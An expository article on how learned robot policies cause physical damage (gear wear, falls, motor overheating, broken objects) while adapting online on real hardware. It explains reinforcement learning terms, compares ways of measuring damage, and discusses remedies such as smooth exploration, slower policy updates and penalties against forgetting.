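# Physical damage from poorly performing robot policies during online adaptation on real hardware

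## Learned robot policies and online adaptation

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into motor commands. To train it by reinforcement learning, engineers define a numerical score for good behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (its weights) by trial and error to raise that score. For walking robots, this trial and error mostly takes place in a simulator. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) describes training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to build locomotion controllers. In most existing systems, learning happens before the robot goes to work, according to *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026). Online adaptation instead means changing the policy, or a model that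 the robot plans with, using data that the robot gathers while operating.

A robot that adapts online has to act before its policy works well. In simulation, a failed trial uses up computing time, but the program can reset the fallen robot and continue, often with thousands of copies running in parallel. On hardware, a failed trial can wreck a gearbox, break an object or injure a bystander. Kumar, Fu and colleagues, in *RMA* (2021), expected that a quadruped with no prior experience of rocky ground would fail often and seriously damage itself. They doubted that anyone could practicably collect even three to five minutes of the walking data it would have to learn from.

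One example illustrates the terms that follow. A four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg, similar to Unitree's A1, has learned to walk in simulation. Someone then straps a 7 kg box to its back and sets it on a wet tile floor.

### Policy, reward and return

In Kumar and colleagues' controller for the A1, the policy receives thirty numbers describing the robot's current state, twelve giving the policy's previous command, and eight summarizing conditions such as friction and payload. A hundred times a second, it outputs a desired joint position for each of the twelve motors, and a simpler controller converts these positions into torques. The policy is usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s.

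The reward is the score for a single time step, which Kumar and colleagues calculate by adding ten weighted terms. One term rewards forward speed up to 0.35 metres per second, with a weight of 20. The others penalise problems such as sideways drift, hard ground impacts, abrupt changes of torque and feet that slide while touching the ground. A robot walking at 0.35 metres per second therefore gets 7 points per time step from the speed term. If it slides across the tiles at 0.1 metres per second, it gets 2, minus a penalty for its sliding feet.

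An episode is one attempt with a beginning and an end, for instance ten seconds of walking, or less if the robot falls. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and it is the quantity that a reinforcement learner tries to raise. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly, so that the return becomes

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

with γ a number a little below 1. When a fall ends the episode, the robot forfeits whatever it would have earned in the remaining steps.

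A policy is low-performing if its return on the wet floor is much lower than adaptation would eventually reach, but this does not by itself make it dangerous. A robot that stays still earns no reward for speed and breaks nothing. A fast gait may earn a high return and still wear out the gears if the penalty on impacts is small enough.

### Exploration and the critic

A learner cannot find a better gait by only repeating its current one. It has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best and learning from the results. A common way to produce exploration is to have the network output a range of commands instead of a single one. *SHOES* (Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka, 2026), a method for adapting a quadruped to footwear, uses this type of policy. For each joint, the policy outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve, and the command is drawn at random from that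 curve. On the tiles, one draw might shorten a stride and keep the foot from sliding, while another might lengthen the stride.

The learner then has to work out which sampled actions were good, which is hard when a bad step does not cause a fall until a second later. Many algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. In the usual procedure, described by As and colleagues, the robot stores each step in a memory called the replay buffer, recording the state, action, next state and reward. Training moves the critic's estimate for each stored step towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. A separate update then shifts the policy, called the actor in this setup, towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values.

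If learning stops before deployment, the robot needs only the actor, so the critic can use quantities that are available in simulation but that the real robot cannot measure. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) describes such a setup, in which the critic receives this privileged information during training while the actor receives only real-world observations. If learning continues on hardware, the robot also needs the critic, and a critic that takes the exact friction coefficient as an input cannot be used there unchanged. Even a critic without such inputs starts with estimates learned on simulated floors.

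### The sim-to-real gap

The quadruped struggles on the tiles partly because of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator's physics and those of the real robot. Kumar and colleagues trace this gap to three causes: the robot differs from its model, real terrain differs from simulated terrain, and the simulator gets physical processes such as contact forces wrong. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) lists more causes, several of which are relevant to the loaded robot. Simulators reduce contact to a few points and a simplified law of friction, whereas a real foot sticks, slips and detaches. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and lowers the motors' maximum torque. They also tend to leave out wear, which changes the play in the joints over time.

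Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap between two worlds from the performance gap, which belongs to a particular policy π:

G_perf = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected return. The distinction matters because the two need not move together. A policy that tolerates many kinds of floor can do well on a real one that the simulator gets wrong. In the other direction, a policy may owe its high simulated return to a flaw in the simulator, and lose it on contact with the real ground.

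The box creates another kind of mismatch because it changes the robot after training. Even a perfect simulator would not have prevented this mismatch unless somebody had thought to simulate the box. Tsuruhara and colleagues study the same kind of mismatch, in which shoes change the robot's feet, weight and grip after the policy has learned to walk barefoot.

Designers try to anticipate such changes with domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions during training. Kumar and colleagues varied friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, payloads from zero to 6 kg, and motor strengths from 90 to 110 per cent of nominal. These ranges probably cover wet tiles, but they exclude a 7 kg payload. Wider ranges cover more cases, but the policy then learns what Frey and colleagues call an average solution, which suits no particular robot or floor especially well. Designers therefore still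 have a reason to adapt the policy after deployment.

### Three things called adaptation

Researchers use the word for procedures that expose a robot to quite different risks.

The most direct way to adapt a policy is to keep updating its weights by trial and error. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) does this with an A1. The robot tries to walk in a new place and may fall because the ground does not suit the gait it learned in simulation. It gets up, tries a few more times, and updates the policy from this experience with the same algorithm that trained it in the simulator. SHOES instead freezes the original network of roughly 190,000 parameters and trains about 5,600 new ones around it. The new parameters initially leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, so its first step on hardware is no worse than it would have been under the old policy. Adaptation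 is limited to 30,000 control steps, or ten minutes of walking at fifty steps a second.

A second approach replaces trial and error with updates to a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible actions and carries out the most promising one. On the tiles, the model might predict that a push of the hind legs will move the body two centimetres forward, while the sensors measure only one. That error is enough to update the model. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018) use the most recent time steps to correct the model, then rely on the corrected version for the next few. The cycle takes less than a second and repeats continually because the floor may change at any moment.

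The remaining procedure changes no weights while the robot works. Instead, the policy infers its situation from recent sensor history. In RMA, a second network uses the last half second of states and commands to estimate the eight-number summary of conditions mentioned above, and it updates this estimate about ten times a second. This can work because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on friction and load. Both networks were trained in simulation, the second by comparing its estimates with the true values from the simulator. The robot on the tiles therefore walks differently within a fraction of a second.

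Only trial-and-error learning inherently requires bad actions. To discover that a short stride works better than a long one on wet tiles, the learner needs evidence about both, and nobody can know beforehand which variation will end in a fall. Old data can reduce the number of attempts but can't eliminate them, because the simulated floor behaves differently from the real one.

A dynamics model can improve with data from any movement, good or bad, and so can an estimate drawn from history. With either one, the robot can detect that its feet are slipping without first having to fall. It can still act poorly while the model or estimate is wrong, and a loaded robot may lose its balance in that time. The dynamics model also receives corrections only for movements the robot has made, so after a minute of slow walking in a straight line, it may still be badly wrong about a fast turn.

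The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) also keeps the policy's weights fixed after training, but gives the policy a much longer memory that carries over from one trial to the next. If the robot falls in an early trial, its memory of the fall helps determine how it moves in later ones. A method with fixed weights can therefore gain information by falling, much as a reinforcement learner would.

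Fixed-weight methods take fewer bad actions because of their training. Smith and colleagues object that such a policy can adapt only within the range of conditions it met in simulation. If the real floor differs in a way the simulator's designer did not foresee, the policy may fail, and it cannot improve further because its weights are fixed. Continued learning would allow further improvement, but with more failed attempts on the real robot. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but it does not establish how often robots will meet conditions unusual enough to justify the extra failures.

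### Meta-learning and its two loops

Meta-learning aims to reduce the number of attempts needed by training a system on many related tasks, so that it can learn a new one from little data. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot chef that must learn a policy for its buyer's kitchen, which has its own layout and appliances, and pots and spices hidden in cupboards. Learning from scratch there would take too long and could be dangerous, because early behaviour is random. Training the robot beforehand in a single kitchen would not prepare it to adapt to another. Meta-learning instead trains it across many kitchens, in simulation or under supervision, to adapt to a new one. Beck and colleagues describe the chef as an aspiration and say that applications so far concern narrower problems of manipulation and locomotion.

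The procedure has two loops. The inner loop adapts to one task. A task is one setting the robot may face, such as a particular kitchen or a particular combination of floor and payload. The inner loop takes the data D collected on that task and returns adapted parameters φ = f_θ(D). The outer loop trains f. It draws a task, runs the inner loop on it for a few episodes, scores the resulting policies, and changes the meta-parameters θ so that the inner loop will do better on the next task. The designer chooses whether the score includes the early, clumsy episodes. The outer loop stops after many tasks, and only the inner loop runs on the wet tiles.

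Any of the three kinds of adaptation can serve as the inner loop. In MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), it is an ordinary learning step on the policy's weights, and the outer loop searches for starting weights from which such a step helps most:

φ₁ = φ₀ + α∇J(φ₀).

Here φ₀ are the starting weights, ∇J is the direction in weight space that raises the estimated return, and α is the size of the step. Nagabandi and colleagues apply the same idea to a dynamics model, so the step improves predictions instead of return. In RL² (short for "fast RL via slow RL"), the inner loop is the memory of a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each time step to the next. On the new task, the network's weights stay fixed and only this state changes.

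These choices affect how long the quadruped walks with a poor policy. MAML has to collect complete episodes before it can update the policy, so the robot must run at least one episode on the tiles with its starting weights. RL² can respond after every time step. However, Beck and colleagues warn that RL² may generalize poorly to tasks outside the range used in training, whereas MAML's learning step can, under certain conditions, still find a policy for them. Both methods need considerably more training data than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the outer loop can collect most of it before the real robot is used.

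## What damage is and how it is measured

Damage is physical harm that outlasts the episode in which it happens. A real robot starts each episode with any damage its gears and feet took in earlier ones. Researchers need to quantify damage to compare how much of it different learning methods cause. Inspecting every part after every episode is impractical, so they usually count something easier, such as falls.

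### Kinds of damage

Wear builds up while the robot keeps working. *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (Raffin, 2025) puts wear from exploration first among the challenges of training on hardware. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler et al., 2026) describes wear on a four-legged research robot weighing 1.2 kg. Repeated impacts wore holes in the robot's feet, accumulated stress cracked its leg housings, and the plastic gears in its cheaper motors wore down. Walking on a fibreboard floor also produced a fine dust that changed the friction under the feet, so wear can alter the conditions the policy is adapting to.

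Breakage is sudden and usually follows a fall, a collision or an overload, but some breaks are probably the end of a slow process. A leg of the Open Ant broke during one learning experiment, and the experimenters repaired it within ten minutes. They noticed that a screw was missing, which may have shifted the load onto the rest of the leg. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) found that screws work loose with use in a robot that learns to play video games by moving a real joystick.

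A robot can also harm the things it handles. In Javed and colleagues' experiments, the robot's jerky motion wore out a joystick, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of harm in simulated households, where a robot may drop a bottle, crush an egg, overheat a toy or spill water on a laptop.

Injury to people differs from damage to the robot because nobody can accept it as a routine part of training. An hour of data may justify breaking a robot's leg that takes ten minutes to repair, but it doesn't justify breaking a person's finger. Researchers also have good reason to avoid collecting data on injuries. The experiments in *SafeExplorer* (2026), which presents a method for reducing falls during training, ran entirely in simulation and involved nothing that could affect bystanders. Engineers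 guard against injury mainly by limiting force and speed near people.

### Damage and low performance

A low return does not necessarily mean damage, as with the quadruped that stays still. A high return can also come with damage. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) compared nine exploration methods on a simulated two-legged robot called Leo and found that the method with the highest return also caused the most falls.

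Its gait was also rougher, with high leg lifts and large steps. After learning, its swinging leg moved at an average of 0.87 metres per second just before the heel struck the ground, compared with 0.66 after learning with a more common exploration method. The higher speed gives the same leg about 70 per cent more kinetic energy at each step. These averages come from only five learning runs per method, with standard deviations of around 0.2 metres per second, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A designer who chose by return alone would still have picked the method with by far the most falls.

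### The Leo study

The real Leo robot has seven joints, and the last gear in each gearbox is aluminium. According to a thesis by Meijdam, cited by Koryakovskiy and colleagues, these gearboxes withstand only five minutes of learning from scratch. Large, rapid changes in motor torque cause the damage. Koryakovskiy and colleagues studied how much of it a better choice of exploration strategy could prevent. They worked in simulation because experiments on the real robot would have kept damaging it.

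About thirty times a second, the simulated controller chooses one of seven voltages for each motor it controls, spaced evenly from −10.7 to +10.7 volts. The learning algorithm, SARSA, estimates the return that each choice would bring. The exploration methods differ in how they turn these estimates into a command:

- Greedy always takes the choice with the highest estimate.
- ε-greedy does the same 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks any of the choices at random.
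- PADA (Previous Action-Dependent Action) also picks at random 5 per cent of the time, but every command must lie within one voltage step of the previous one. PADA-2 allows two steps.
- Ornstein-Uhlenbeck exploration, or OU, adds noise to every greedy command. Each value of the noise stays close to the last, so a push in one direction can persist for seconds.

The remaining methods combine these. OU-PADA, for instance, adds the slowly changing noise to a greedy choice that must lie within one step of the previous command.

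Gears have a little play between their teeth. When the torque changes direction, the teeth cross this gap and engage on the other side, which stresses the metal. Koryakovskiy and colleagues add up the effect of these reversals:

J = Σ 1 / (45 N_k).

The sum runs over all torque reversals during learning. N_k is the number of load cycles the gear would survive at the torque of reversal k. The 45 is the number of teeth on the gear, which the formula assumes share the load equally. The gear fails when J reaches 1. A strong reversal adds more to J than a weak one because the gear survives fewer of them.

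As an invented example, suppose that every reversal is of a strength that the gear survives 2,000 times (N_k = 2,000). Each reversal then adds 1/90,000 to J, so at ten reversals a second the gear lasts 150 minutes. If the torque rises until N_k is only 200, the gear lasts 15 minutes. If the controller reversed half as often, the gear would last twice as long at either torque.

The table below gives averages over 50 simulated learning runs for seven of the nine methods. The time to failure is the time from the start of learning until the first gear fails. J keeps rising after that, so a total of 79 means the robot would have used up about 79 gears.

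| Exploration method | Gear fatigue J | Minutes to first gear failure | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68.7 | 4.4 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | 79.1 | 4.4 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| ε-OU (OU noise on 5% of steps) | 63.2 | 4.4 | 2,098 | 2,012 |
| PADA | 1.9 | 339 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| PADA-2 | 4.9 | 73 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| OU | 58.3 | 5.2 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| OU-PADA | 2.9 | 378 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

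With PADA, the first gear lasted 77 times as long as with ε-greedy, but the robot fell 44 per cent more often. Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that a robot about to fall may need to reverse a motor at once, which PADA prevents. This is plausible because, in their set-up, PADA takes six time steps, or a fifth of a second, to go from full voltage in one direction to full voltage in the other, and a stumbling robot may not have that long. PADA-2, which halves the delay, cut the falls to 2,962 and raised fatigue from 1.9 to 4.9, as expected if their explanation is right.

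Koryakovskiy and colleagues write in one place that choosing actions close to the previous one "dramatically reduces" the mean time before failure, but this is evidently a slip, because their results show a large increase. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for PADA's mean time of 339 minutes extends about 250 minutes either way, so OU-PADA's small lead over PADA is not evidence that it performs better.

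No method did best on both wear and falls. The paper presents this as a trade-off, which holds among the methods with the least wear but not across all the methods in the table. PADA-2 caused fewer falls than ε-greedy and about one-sixteenth of the fatigue, with no clear difference in return. ε-OU reduced falls by 40 per cent and left the other measures about the same. On these results ε-greedy was a poor choice for Leo, and Koryakovskiy and colleagues advise against using it on a real robot.

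The greedy method never takes a deliberately random action, yet its gears failed as early as those under ε-greedy, so random exploration cannot be the main source of the wear. A more likely source is the untrained policy, whose poor early estimates may favour a different voltage from one moment to the next. Consistent with this, fatigue accumulated more slowly after about 25 minutes of learning. Later work on current robots has pursued smoother exploration, but the greedy result suggests that smoothing only the random actions may leave much of the wear.

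Only some of the findings have been tested on hardware. Meijdam had tested the finding on wear with a real motor of Leo's type, and limiting the changes in its control signal made it last longer. The findings on falls come only from simulation. J also leaves out impacts, so the harder heel strikes after OU learning add nothing to OU's score of 58. The best method also depends on the robot. Koryakovskiy and colleagues recommend the PADA family where gears are fragile and falls do little damage, as with Leo, and the greedy method or ε-OU where falls do serious damage. OU might be the practical choice for a robot that has hardened steel gears and suffers little damage from crashes, even though it led to 15,919 falls.

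### Proxies for damage

Calculating J requires a fatigue model of a particular gear, and the result applies only to that gear. Most studies instead use a proxy, a quantity that is easy to record and tends to rise with damage.

Falls are the usual proxy for damage in walking robots. *SafeExplorer* justifies counting them by arguing that fewer falls mean a lower chance of hardware damage, which holds if everything else stays the same. In the Leo study, everything else did not stay the same. Ranking methods by falls would have put ε-greedy ahead of PADA, although ε-greedy destroyed the first gear in minutes instead of hours. A count also gives every fall the same weight. The Open Ant can roll onto its back and keep walking if its knees have their full range of motion, whereas a heavy humanoid may need repairs after a single fall.

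A record of falls does not show when motors are about to overheat. *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a real Unitree A1 walked on flat ground at one metre per second with 3 kg on its back. Under a policy trained in simulation without regard to temperature, the front-left knee motor overheated and the robot stopped after about seven minutes. Under a policy that received motor temperatures as input and was penalised for heating, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until its battery was empty. The two walks began at different motor temperatures, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Although neither policy was learning during the test, a robot that adapts on hardware could overheat in the same way.

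For robot arms, a common proxy for damage is the constraint violation, an event that the designers have declared unacceptable. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues count what they call intervention-requiring failures, such as breaking a glass or knocking an object out of reach. They trained a real Franka arm for 50 episodes on each of three tasks and report 73 per cent fewer such failures with their method than with the baseline. In one task, the arm pushes an object to a target behind a wall, and any contact between object and wall is a failure. The object was only "assumed to be fragile", so the count records collisions that might have broken something, but not how hard they were. In another task, the arm kicks a ball, and the failure is the ball rolling out of bounds, which means somebody has to fetch it but harms nothing. The algorithm scores both events as 1 and anything the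 designers did not think to forbid as 0.

Balaji and colleagues replace this yes-or-no cost with a graded one. Each part of each simulated object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100 and loses some of it when a load, a temperature or an amount of liquid exceeds what the part tolerates. For mechanical damage, the simulator first calculates a load

L = αF∥ + βF⊥,

where F∥ is the contact force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, as in an impact, and F⊥ is the remaining force, as when a gripper squeezes a cup. The weights α and β set how sensitive the part is to each. The loss of health in one time step is then

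d = Λ · max(L − L₀, 0),

where L₀ is the load that the part tolerates and Λ determines how fast it deteriorates beyond that. An object's health is that of its worst part, so a robot with one ruined leg counts as ruined.

A cup might have a tolerance of 50 newtons and a Λ of half a point per newton (both values are invented). It would lose 15 points from a knock that reaches 80 newtons for one time step, and 5 points from a knock of 60 newtons. The score therefore distinguishes a hard collision from a light one, which a count of violations cannot do. It also distinguishes a task done safely from one that damaged the crockery. However, the cup would lose no points from a thousand knocks of 49 newtons, so the model misses fatigue from repeated small loads, which J was designed to capture. The score's accuracy also depends on its coefficients, which the user of the simulator chooses.

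Human interventions are also easy to count on hardware, but people step in for many reasons. In Lupu and colleagues' experiments, most interruptions occurred because the robot had caught its legs in its own power and data cables, but one was due to a broken leg. Cable problems interrupted one learning algorithm more than the other, partly because its policies moved the robot more. A simple total would count a tangled cable the same as a broken leg, and would penalize the algorithm that produced more walking.

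The intervention count can also stay at zero while parts deteriorate. Javed and colleagues' robot learned six games over about 145 hours with no human intervention, after they had replaced parts that failed in earlier versions. The plastic gears in the first motors wore out after extended use, and in one build a plastic connecting piece broke. Counting interventions would have revealed neither problem until a part stopped working. The final version's metal gears showed no sign of wear after several weeks of continuous use, which is better evidence of durability than the lack of interventions.

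The proxy closest to gear wear is the action rate, the squared change between successive commands:

‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖².

Designers often include it in the reward as a penalty, so that the policy learns to move smoothly. In the Leo study, PADA produced the smallest changes between commands of all nine methods. It did protect the gears, and it also led to more than 5,000 falls. Smoothness does not prevent overheating either. Qian and colleagues' first policy had been trained with a penalty on the action rate and another on jerky sequences of commands, and it still overheated the knee. Their thermal model explains why:

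C · dT/dt = I²R_d − (T − T_E)/R.

Here T is the motor's temperature, T_E the temperature of its surroundings, C its heat capacity, I the current, R_d the electrical resistance of the windings, and R the resistance to heat flowing out. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so a leg that holds twice the torque produces about four times the heat, even if the command never changes.

The action rate also describes the policy's commands, which can differ from the motor's actual motion. In Javed and colleagues' robot, the learning algorithm chose among eighteen joystick movements, and a simpler controller in each motor carried out the choice. With the manufacturer's default settings, this controller moved the joystick in jerks and wore it out. After the team changed the settings and added a current limit, one joystick lasted for weeks. The same sequence of choices, with the same action rate,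 could therefore be harsh or gentle on the joystick depending on how the controller was configured.

Measurements from the motors are more direct evidence of damage. Many motors report their current and temperature, which reflect the actual load rather than the policy's commands. How to interpret these readings still depends on the hardware. Lupu and colleagues saw repeated overheating warnings from the knees of their cheaper robot, then stalled the motors under a heavy weight to test them. One of the cheaper motors shut down after about 30 minutes, at its limit of 72°C, while the stronger motors, which have a limit of 80°C, kept running. By their calculation, the cheaper robot needs about 0.54 newton-metres at the knee with two legs on the ground, but its motor is rated for 0.28. The robot would therefore tend to overheat even under a well-trained policy. A thermal shutdown also protects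 the motor, so it probably means that damage was avoided.

Repair records would be the most direct evidence, but they are hard to compare between studies. Lupu and colleagues give an unusually full list of what broke while they were developing their robot, but it includes a leg shell that someone overloaded by hand, which is unrelated to learning. One caption also attributes the robot's broken leg to a trial of SARSA, while another attributes it to an experiment with a different algorithm. Comparing learning methods would require repair records that give the cause of each failure, the policy in control at the time, and the hours of operation before it.

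### What a clean record proves

Robot experiments are short, and many end without any damage. That is weaker evidence than it appears to be. Suppose that a robot has the same probability p of a damaging failure in every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one at which such a record would occur one time in twenty:

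(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For four runs without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 53 per cent on the failure rate. A robot that breaks in half its runs could get through four of them unharmed. Ten clean runs lower the limit to 26 per cent, and fifty lower it to about 6 per cent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent, the robot would have to complete 299 runs without a failure. When the number of runs, n, is large, the limit is close to 3/n.

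The same reasoning applies to hours. Taken alone, Javed and colleagues' 145 hours are compatible with a stoppage rate of about 2 per cent per hour, or some 40 stoppages in 2,000 hours of work. Their weeks of further use suggest that the true rate is far lower, but 145 hours are too few to establish this.

Adaptation also undermines the assumption of a constant rate. The policy changes from run to run, so early runs may be more dangerous than later ones, and a damage-free record on one floor may not hold when the robot adapts to another. Wear, by contrast, raises the risk over time, because parts weaken with use. The plastic gears in Javed and colleagues' first version worked until extended use wore them out, so a damage-free record from their early hours would have been a poor predictor of how they held up later.

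## Why a policy gets worse while it adapts

A robot that begins adapting with a mediocre gait may have a worse one ten minutes later. As and colleagues found that simply continuing to train a simulated policy on the real system can destroy skills it learned in simulation. The decline has at least four causes: exploration noise that shakes the motors, critic estimates that are wrong on real floors, updates that overwrite old skills, and updates that favour actions whose effects the robot has not yet experienced. Each has a remedy, but every remedy restricts the learner, which becomes a problem when the robot's situation has changed a great deal.

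### Noise at every control step

Drawing each command from a bell curve amounts to adding a fresh random number, the noise, to the curve's centre:

a_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t.

Here the centre μ(s_t) is the command the policy would give without exploration, and each ε_t is independent of the one before it. At thirty commands a second, a motor may push harder, then softer, then harder again within a tenth of a second. This shaking causes wear and, as Raffin points out, produces little information, because a real mechanism cannot follow such rapid changes and successive pushes cancel out.

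State-dependent exploration, which Raffin adapted for current algorithms, makes the noise a function of the robot's state:

a_t = μ(s_t) + θs_t.

The random numbers are now in the matrix θ, which the algorithm draws once per episode. The state changes gradually from one step to the next, so the noise does too. Within an episode, the same state also always produces the same deviation. If a draw lengthens the stride whenever the left hind leg is extended, the robot repeats that longer stride throughout the episode, which makes its effect on the return easier to detect.

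Raffin's version, gSDE (generalized state-dependent exploration), redraws θ every n steps because a single draw explores too little in a long episode. It also replaces s_t with the outputs of the policy network's last hidden layer, so the amount of noise no longer depends on the number of sensors or their units.

He compared exploration methods on four simulated walking tasks. His measure of jerkiness runs from 0, for a constant command, to 100, for a command that jumps from one extreme to the other at every step. On a hopping robot, ordinary noise gave a jerkiness of 3.6 and a return of 2,434. Redrawing θ every eight steps lowered jerkiness to 2.4 and raised the return to 2,646. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, jerkiness fell only from 4.8 to 4.1, and the return fell slightly. Without exploration noise, jerkiness was still about half its value with ordinary noise (1.8 on the hopper and 2.6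 on HalfCheetah), so much of it seems to come from the policy itself, as in the Leo study.

The hardware test used the neck of David, a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Four tendons bend the neck, and the policy adjusted the force in each one thirty times a second. Raffin had to cut short the run with ordinary noise because the rapid changes in force damaged the tendons, which rub against their bearings. The same algorithm trained on the neck for two hours with gSDE and, in a separate run, for two hours with a filter that smoothed the commands. The two policies were similarly accurate, with average position errors of 2.65 mm for gSDE and 1.98 mm for the filter, but the filtered policy's commands changed almost twice as much from step to step.

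Those figures describe the finished policies, not how much each method strained the tendons during learning. The only direct evidence on damage is that one run was abandoned and two were completed. That contrast is still striking, although a tendon that rubs on a bearing is probably more sensitive to vibration than a gearbox.

Raffin also used gSDE to train an elastic quadruped, which learned a basic gait in about four hours, and a small racing car, which learned to drive in five to ten minutes. Smooth noise helped protect both robots, but bars also kept the quadruped from tipping over, and a safety driver ended the car's episodes before it could crash.

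Smoother noise may make falls more likely, a risk that the comparison of jerkiness and return could not show. In the Leo study, noise that persisted for seconds led to more falls than any other method. A deviation that gSDE repeats throughout an episode could unbalance a legged robot in the same way, which is another reason to redraw θ often.

### A critic trained on the wrong physics

Even with smooth exploration, updates can make the policy worse because they depend on the critic's estimates, which can be wrong. A critic trained on simulated floors may overestimate the return from long strides on wet tiles. The update then makes long strides more likely. The robot slips into states that it rarely met in simulation, where the critic's estimates are even less reliable, and the next update uses those estimates.

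As and colleagues call this the downward spiral. They recorded it on a simulated race car after a mild change to its physics. As performance fell, the critic increasingly overestimated the car's returns. Such errors do not average out, because the update favours the actions with the highest estimates, including those the critic has overrated.

New data would eventually correct the critic if the policy stopped changing in the meantime. As and colleagues therefore analyse how fast the critic learns compared with the policy. Let e be the gap between the critic's present weights and the weights it would settle on if the policy and the data stayed fixed. If each critic update multiplies this gap by a factor q below 1, then after M updates the resulting error in the next policy update is at most

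β · c · q^M · ‖e‖.

Here β is the size of the policy's learning step, and c describes how strongly the policy update depends on the critic's weights. Suppose q is 0.9 (an invented value). Then 90 per cent of the gap remains after one critic update, but only 12 per cent after twenty. The designer can therefore limit the harm by updating the policy less often or in smaller steps. The formula assumes the critic is already near where it would settle. The move from simulator to reality may put it far away, so the formula is better for explaining why these changes help than for predicting how much.

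As and colleagues tested the remedy on three real robots: a Franka arm that picks up a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 quadruped that follows speed commands, and a remote-controlled race car that has to park. They compared updating the policy once for every twenty critic updates, at a reduced learning rate, with updating both equally often and at the same learning rate. Training with fewer, smaller policy updates improved all three robots, while the alternative was unstable and improved none of them. Since the two methods differed in both update frequency and learning rate, the experiment does not show which mattered more. The arm still learned quickly with the slower policy updates, grasping the cube almost every time after roughly ten minutes of training.

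Leaving the critic from the simulator unchanged does not solve the problem. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) tried this when moving a quadruped's policy from one simulator to another, and the policy failed to reach a good gait. The critic's loss, which measures the error in its estimates, ended at 0.2, compared with 0.007 when the critic adapted too. That is a factor of about 29, although the paper calls it two orders of magnitude.

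### Forgetting skills learned in simulation

A robot can lose skills it has stopped using, even when its estimates are accurate. If the quadruped spends an hour on wet tiles, every update adjusts its weights for wet tiles. The same weights also control how it walks on grass, so its walking there can get worse.

One remedy, used by As and colleagues, is to keep training on old data. They save the replay buffer from simulation and initially take half of each training batch from it. They reduce this share to zero over five episodes, because the simulator's physics are wrong and its data would eventually limit the policy's performance. In their tests, the old data made learning faster and more stable. Starting with mostly real data led to better performance but less stable learning.

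If the simulated data are no longer available, the robot can first run its existing policy for a few episodes without updates, so that the buffer contains examples of competent behaviour. This warm start took five episodes on the quadruped, five on the car (about 21 seconds of driving) and twenty on the arm. Without it, performance dropped noticeably on the quadruped and the car, while the arm learned well either way. Data from earlier real runs helped on all three robots.

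These experiments measured return, so they show that performance can collapse but not how much damage a collapse causes. Human operators were responsible for safety and reset the robots between episodes. For the quadruped, a policy trained on the full range of speeds already worked well on the real robot and left little for adaptation to improve, so As and colleagues deliberately started with a policy trained on a narrow range.

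Another way to preserve old skills is to penalise changes to the weights they depend on. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w̃_i)².

Here w_i is a weight's current value, w̃_i is its value at the end of simulated training, and λ sets the penalty's strength. F_i is the weight's importance, which Josifovski and colleagues estimate by measuring how strongly small changes in the weight affect the probabilities of the policy's actions in simulation. Suppose that one weight has an importance of 0.1 and another 0.001 (invented values). With λ = 1, moving the first weight one unit from its simulation-trained value adds 0.05 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds 0.0005. Training on the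 robot therefore mainly changes weights that mattered little in simulation.

The method also uses a second critic to estimate the cost of safety violations. If this cost is above a set limit, the method updates the policy only to reduce the cost. If the cost is well below the limit, the method updates the policy only to raise the reward, and near the limit it combines the two objectives.

Josifovski and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together on a real KUKA arm. The arm moved two joints to reach four targets, one after another, and an episode ended early if a joint reached a preset limit. Versions optimised for reward alone learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit the joint limits. The cost critic greatly reduced this problem. The penalty on weight changes did not prevent it, but did preserve performance on targets that the arm was not currently practising. Only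 the version with both parts improved on the original policy across all the targets, when reward and safety cost were added together.

A policy that retains what it learned in training can thus still learn to break safety limits. Retention also made the version with both parts slower to become safe when the original policy performed badly on a target. A smaller λ would let the policy change faster but also forget more.

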